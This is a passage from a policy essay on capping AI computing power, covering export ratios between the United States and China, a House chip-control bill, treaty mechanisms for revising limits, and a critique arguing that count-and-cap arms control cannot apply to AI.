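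The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, set a schedule for cutting their use and a way to revise it. At first, it required developed countries to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the 1990s. As the evidence of damage worsened, the parties agreed to phase them out almost entirely by 1996. If the parties can't reach consensus, they can tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote. The United States and China are unlikely to accept majority votes on AI, but they could agree on a schedule that applies unless both vote to change it.

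### Ratios between parties

A ratio limits one party's computing power to a share of another's. It adjusts automatically to better chips, and it still works when algorithms improve, as long as both sides have the improvements. Because the limit is relative, it does not restrict total computing power, and two countries could each increase theirs a hundredfold without changing the ratio. It is therefore more useful to a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival than to one that wants to prevent dangerous training.

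American proposals for limiting China's computing power differ mainly in how much they would allow. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace estimate that the United States has between 9 and 12 times as much as China. They suggest allowing exports until the ratio is about 8 or 9 to 1. The House Select Committee on the CCP proposed limiting China to 10% of the American total. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, then proposed a stricter limit in a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026). The bill would generally deny licences that took the total for China and several other countries above 5% of the American stock, measured separately for each metric. If Phillips-Robins and Tan are right, China alone already has between 8% and 11%, so the bill would stop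 most sales immediately.

The bill would also limit each American chip to 110% of the performance of the best Chinese chip in mass production, provided that Chinese factories made enough of that chip to meet a quarter of demand. Phillips-Robins and Tan report that the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, so it would exceed the limit on both measures. The H20 would also exceed it, because its memory bandwidth is about 25% higher than the 910C's, even though it has much less processing power.

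A limit set as a ratio of American purchases depends on which chips are counted. CNAS estimates that American customers had bought about 1.7 million H200s, so the January rule's 50% ratio would allow 850,000 for China. American purchases have nearly stopped because buyers now prefer newer chips, so for now this ratio works much like a fixed cap. If every other eligible chip were included, the allowance would be equivalent to 2.3 million H200s.

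Applying the same 50% ratio to newer chips would be a much bigger concession. Suppose the United States has ten units of computing power and China has one. If the United States bought another ten and China bought five, the US advantage would fall from 10:1 to about 3.3:1.

The main practical difficulty is estimating the other side's stock. For 2025, the Trump administration expected Huawei to make 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis expected about 800,000. If all were as fast as the 910C, the difference would be about 450,000 H100-equivalents. Phillips-Robins and Tan add that a mistaken annual estimate could lead the government to approve or block a whole year of orders, and the chips would remain in use for years. They recommend deciding in advance which error would be worse and setting the ratio accordingly.

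Treaty inspections could reduce this uncertainty, but the weaker party would also have to accept its position. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States, Britain and Japan battleship tonnage in the ratio 5 to 5 to 3. Japan came to resent its lower share, and in 1934 it announced that it would leave.

### Revision by a technical body

Under the draft treaty, a technical body would revise the limits, drawing on its evaluations of models from the medium-sized training runs it monitors. If waiting would be a security risk, its director could immediately change how large a cluster can be without being monitored. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's governing council approved it. The council's initial members, the United States and China, would each have a veto, so either could restore a limit that the experts considered dangerously loose.

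The U.S. House of Representatives bill would make the government's metrics harder to change. The Commerce Department could not add, modify or remove a metric until two years after its first assessment, which would come within nine months of the bill becoming law. The department would have to give Congress 90 days' notice, and either of two committees could block a modification or removal, but not an addition. NVIDIA was selling the A800 about a month after the 2022 rule, so a delay of almost three years would give chipmakers plenty of time to exploit a property the government doesn't measure.

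Predictability helps owners, who expect to use their servers for five or six years. It also protects a limit from being loosened for political reasons. CNAS calls the January export rule a statement of current policy rather than a hard constraint, because the administration can change it or approve larger sales at any time.

A treaty could make changes to the limit predictable by fixing the definitions in the main text, putting the thresholds in an annex and reviewing them on set dates, with several months' notice to owners. The most important choice is what happens if the parties disagree. If the old thresholds stay in force, the limit effectively loosens with every improvement in algorithms, and a party that wants it looser only has to refuse to vote. That party would have to make its case if a scheduled reduction took effect instead. Governments may be less willing to sign a treaty with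 automatic reductions, but one without them would probably not work for long.

### Can anyone count and cap a general-purpose technology?

Some critics reject all of these designs. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) do so in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper published in July 2026 by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They argue that it is a category error to apply arms control's "count-and-cap verification logic" to AI, because AI is a general-purpose capability, not a class of weapons. One model can write a legal brief, draft fraudulent emails and help design proteins on the same day, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. They say countries compete through GPU-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run), model parameters, engineers and electricity, and that inspections and ceilings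 can control none of these.

(A note in the paper discloses that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, from a conversation with one of the two, who edited the text. The argument has to be judged on its merits either way.)

Counting chips does not reveal what a model is doing. Scher and colleagues largely accept this, so their draft restricts training, before a dangerous model exists. They also concede that their plan depends on AI development continuing to need a lot of hardware.

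The claim about GPU-hours is weaker, because a limit on chips also limits GPU-hours. Sixteen H100s can provide at most about 140,000 GPU-hours in a year. DeepSeek used about 2.66 million for the main training of its V3 model, so sixteen chips would need 19 years to do the same training by the same methods.

A technology with many uses can still be inspected. Scher and colleagues point out that international inspectors monitor more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, even though the same materials can be used in power stations and bombs. Dodge and Hochberg draw the opposite lesson from nuclear history, arguing that the 1950s Atoms for Peace programme, which shared civilian nuclear technology, sometimes helped countries' weapons programmes. Both points can be true, because inspectors can track declared material while knowledge spreads.

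Dodge and Hochberg want strict American controls on chips, including those already abroad, and on cloud access. Such controls also require someone to know where the chips are and how many a rival can use. The proposals for export ratios show that a government can count and cap computing power without its rival's agreement.

Their political objection is harder to answer. They expect China to sign an agreement only if it gains an advantage, and then to cheat while the United States obeys. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, which other countries knew about but did not punish, and the Soviet Union's record on arms control. A better formula for counting chips would not solve that problem. Scher and colleagues rely on inspections, intelligence and the threat of enforcement instead.

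### When one measure is enough

A more practical objection is that every extra metric adds cost, disputes and delay. The parties have to define it, test it, agree on a threshold and decide how to revise it. Even careful drafting can leave a metric ambiguous. The House bill, for example, requires the government to measure "memory capacity bandwidth", which could mean capacity, bandwidth or both. For each metric, the government would also have to estimate how much hardware China and the other countries have at home, own abroad and can rent.

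Much of this work is counting the chips, which a cap on TPP needs anyway. Once a register lists how many chips of each model a site has, inspectors can calculate the site's total memory by multiplying each count by the memory per chip on that model's data sheet and adding the results. The extra work is mainly negotiating the definition and catching altered hardware, such as gaming cards with added memory.

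A single measure would be enough if the chips in use had similar ratios of memory to speed. For the versions in NVIDIA's racks, the draft's speed and memory limits both allow six B200s or four B300s. A treaty that covered only these chips and the H100 would gain nothing from the memory limit. Adding Rubin would not change that, since Rubin reaches the speed limit first. The memory limit matters only for chips with more memory relative to their speed, such as the H200 and AMD's chips.

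One measure may also be enough if the limit leaves a very large margin. Suppose a treaty banned only training runs as large as Grok 4's, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Even on the draft's optimistic assumptions, sixteen H100s would need 1,000 years to perform that many. If algorithms improved threefold each year for five years, the same chips would still need about four years to train a model that matched Grok 4. Misrating a chip by a factor of two or three would hardly matter at first, and the parties could begin with TPP alone while they negotiated a definition of memory.
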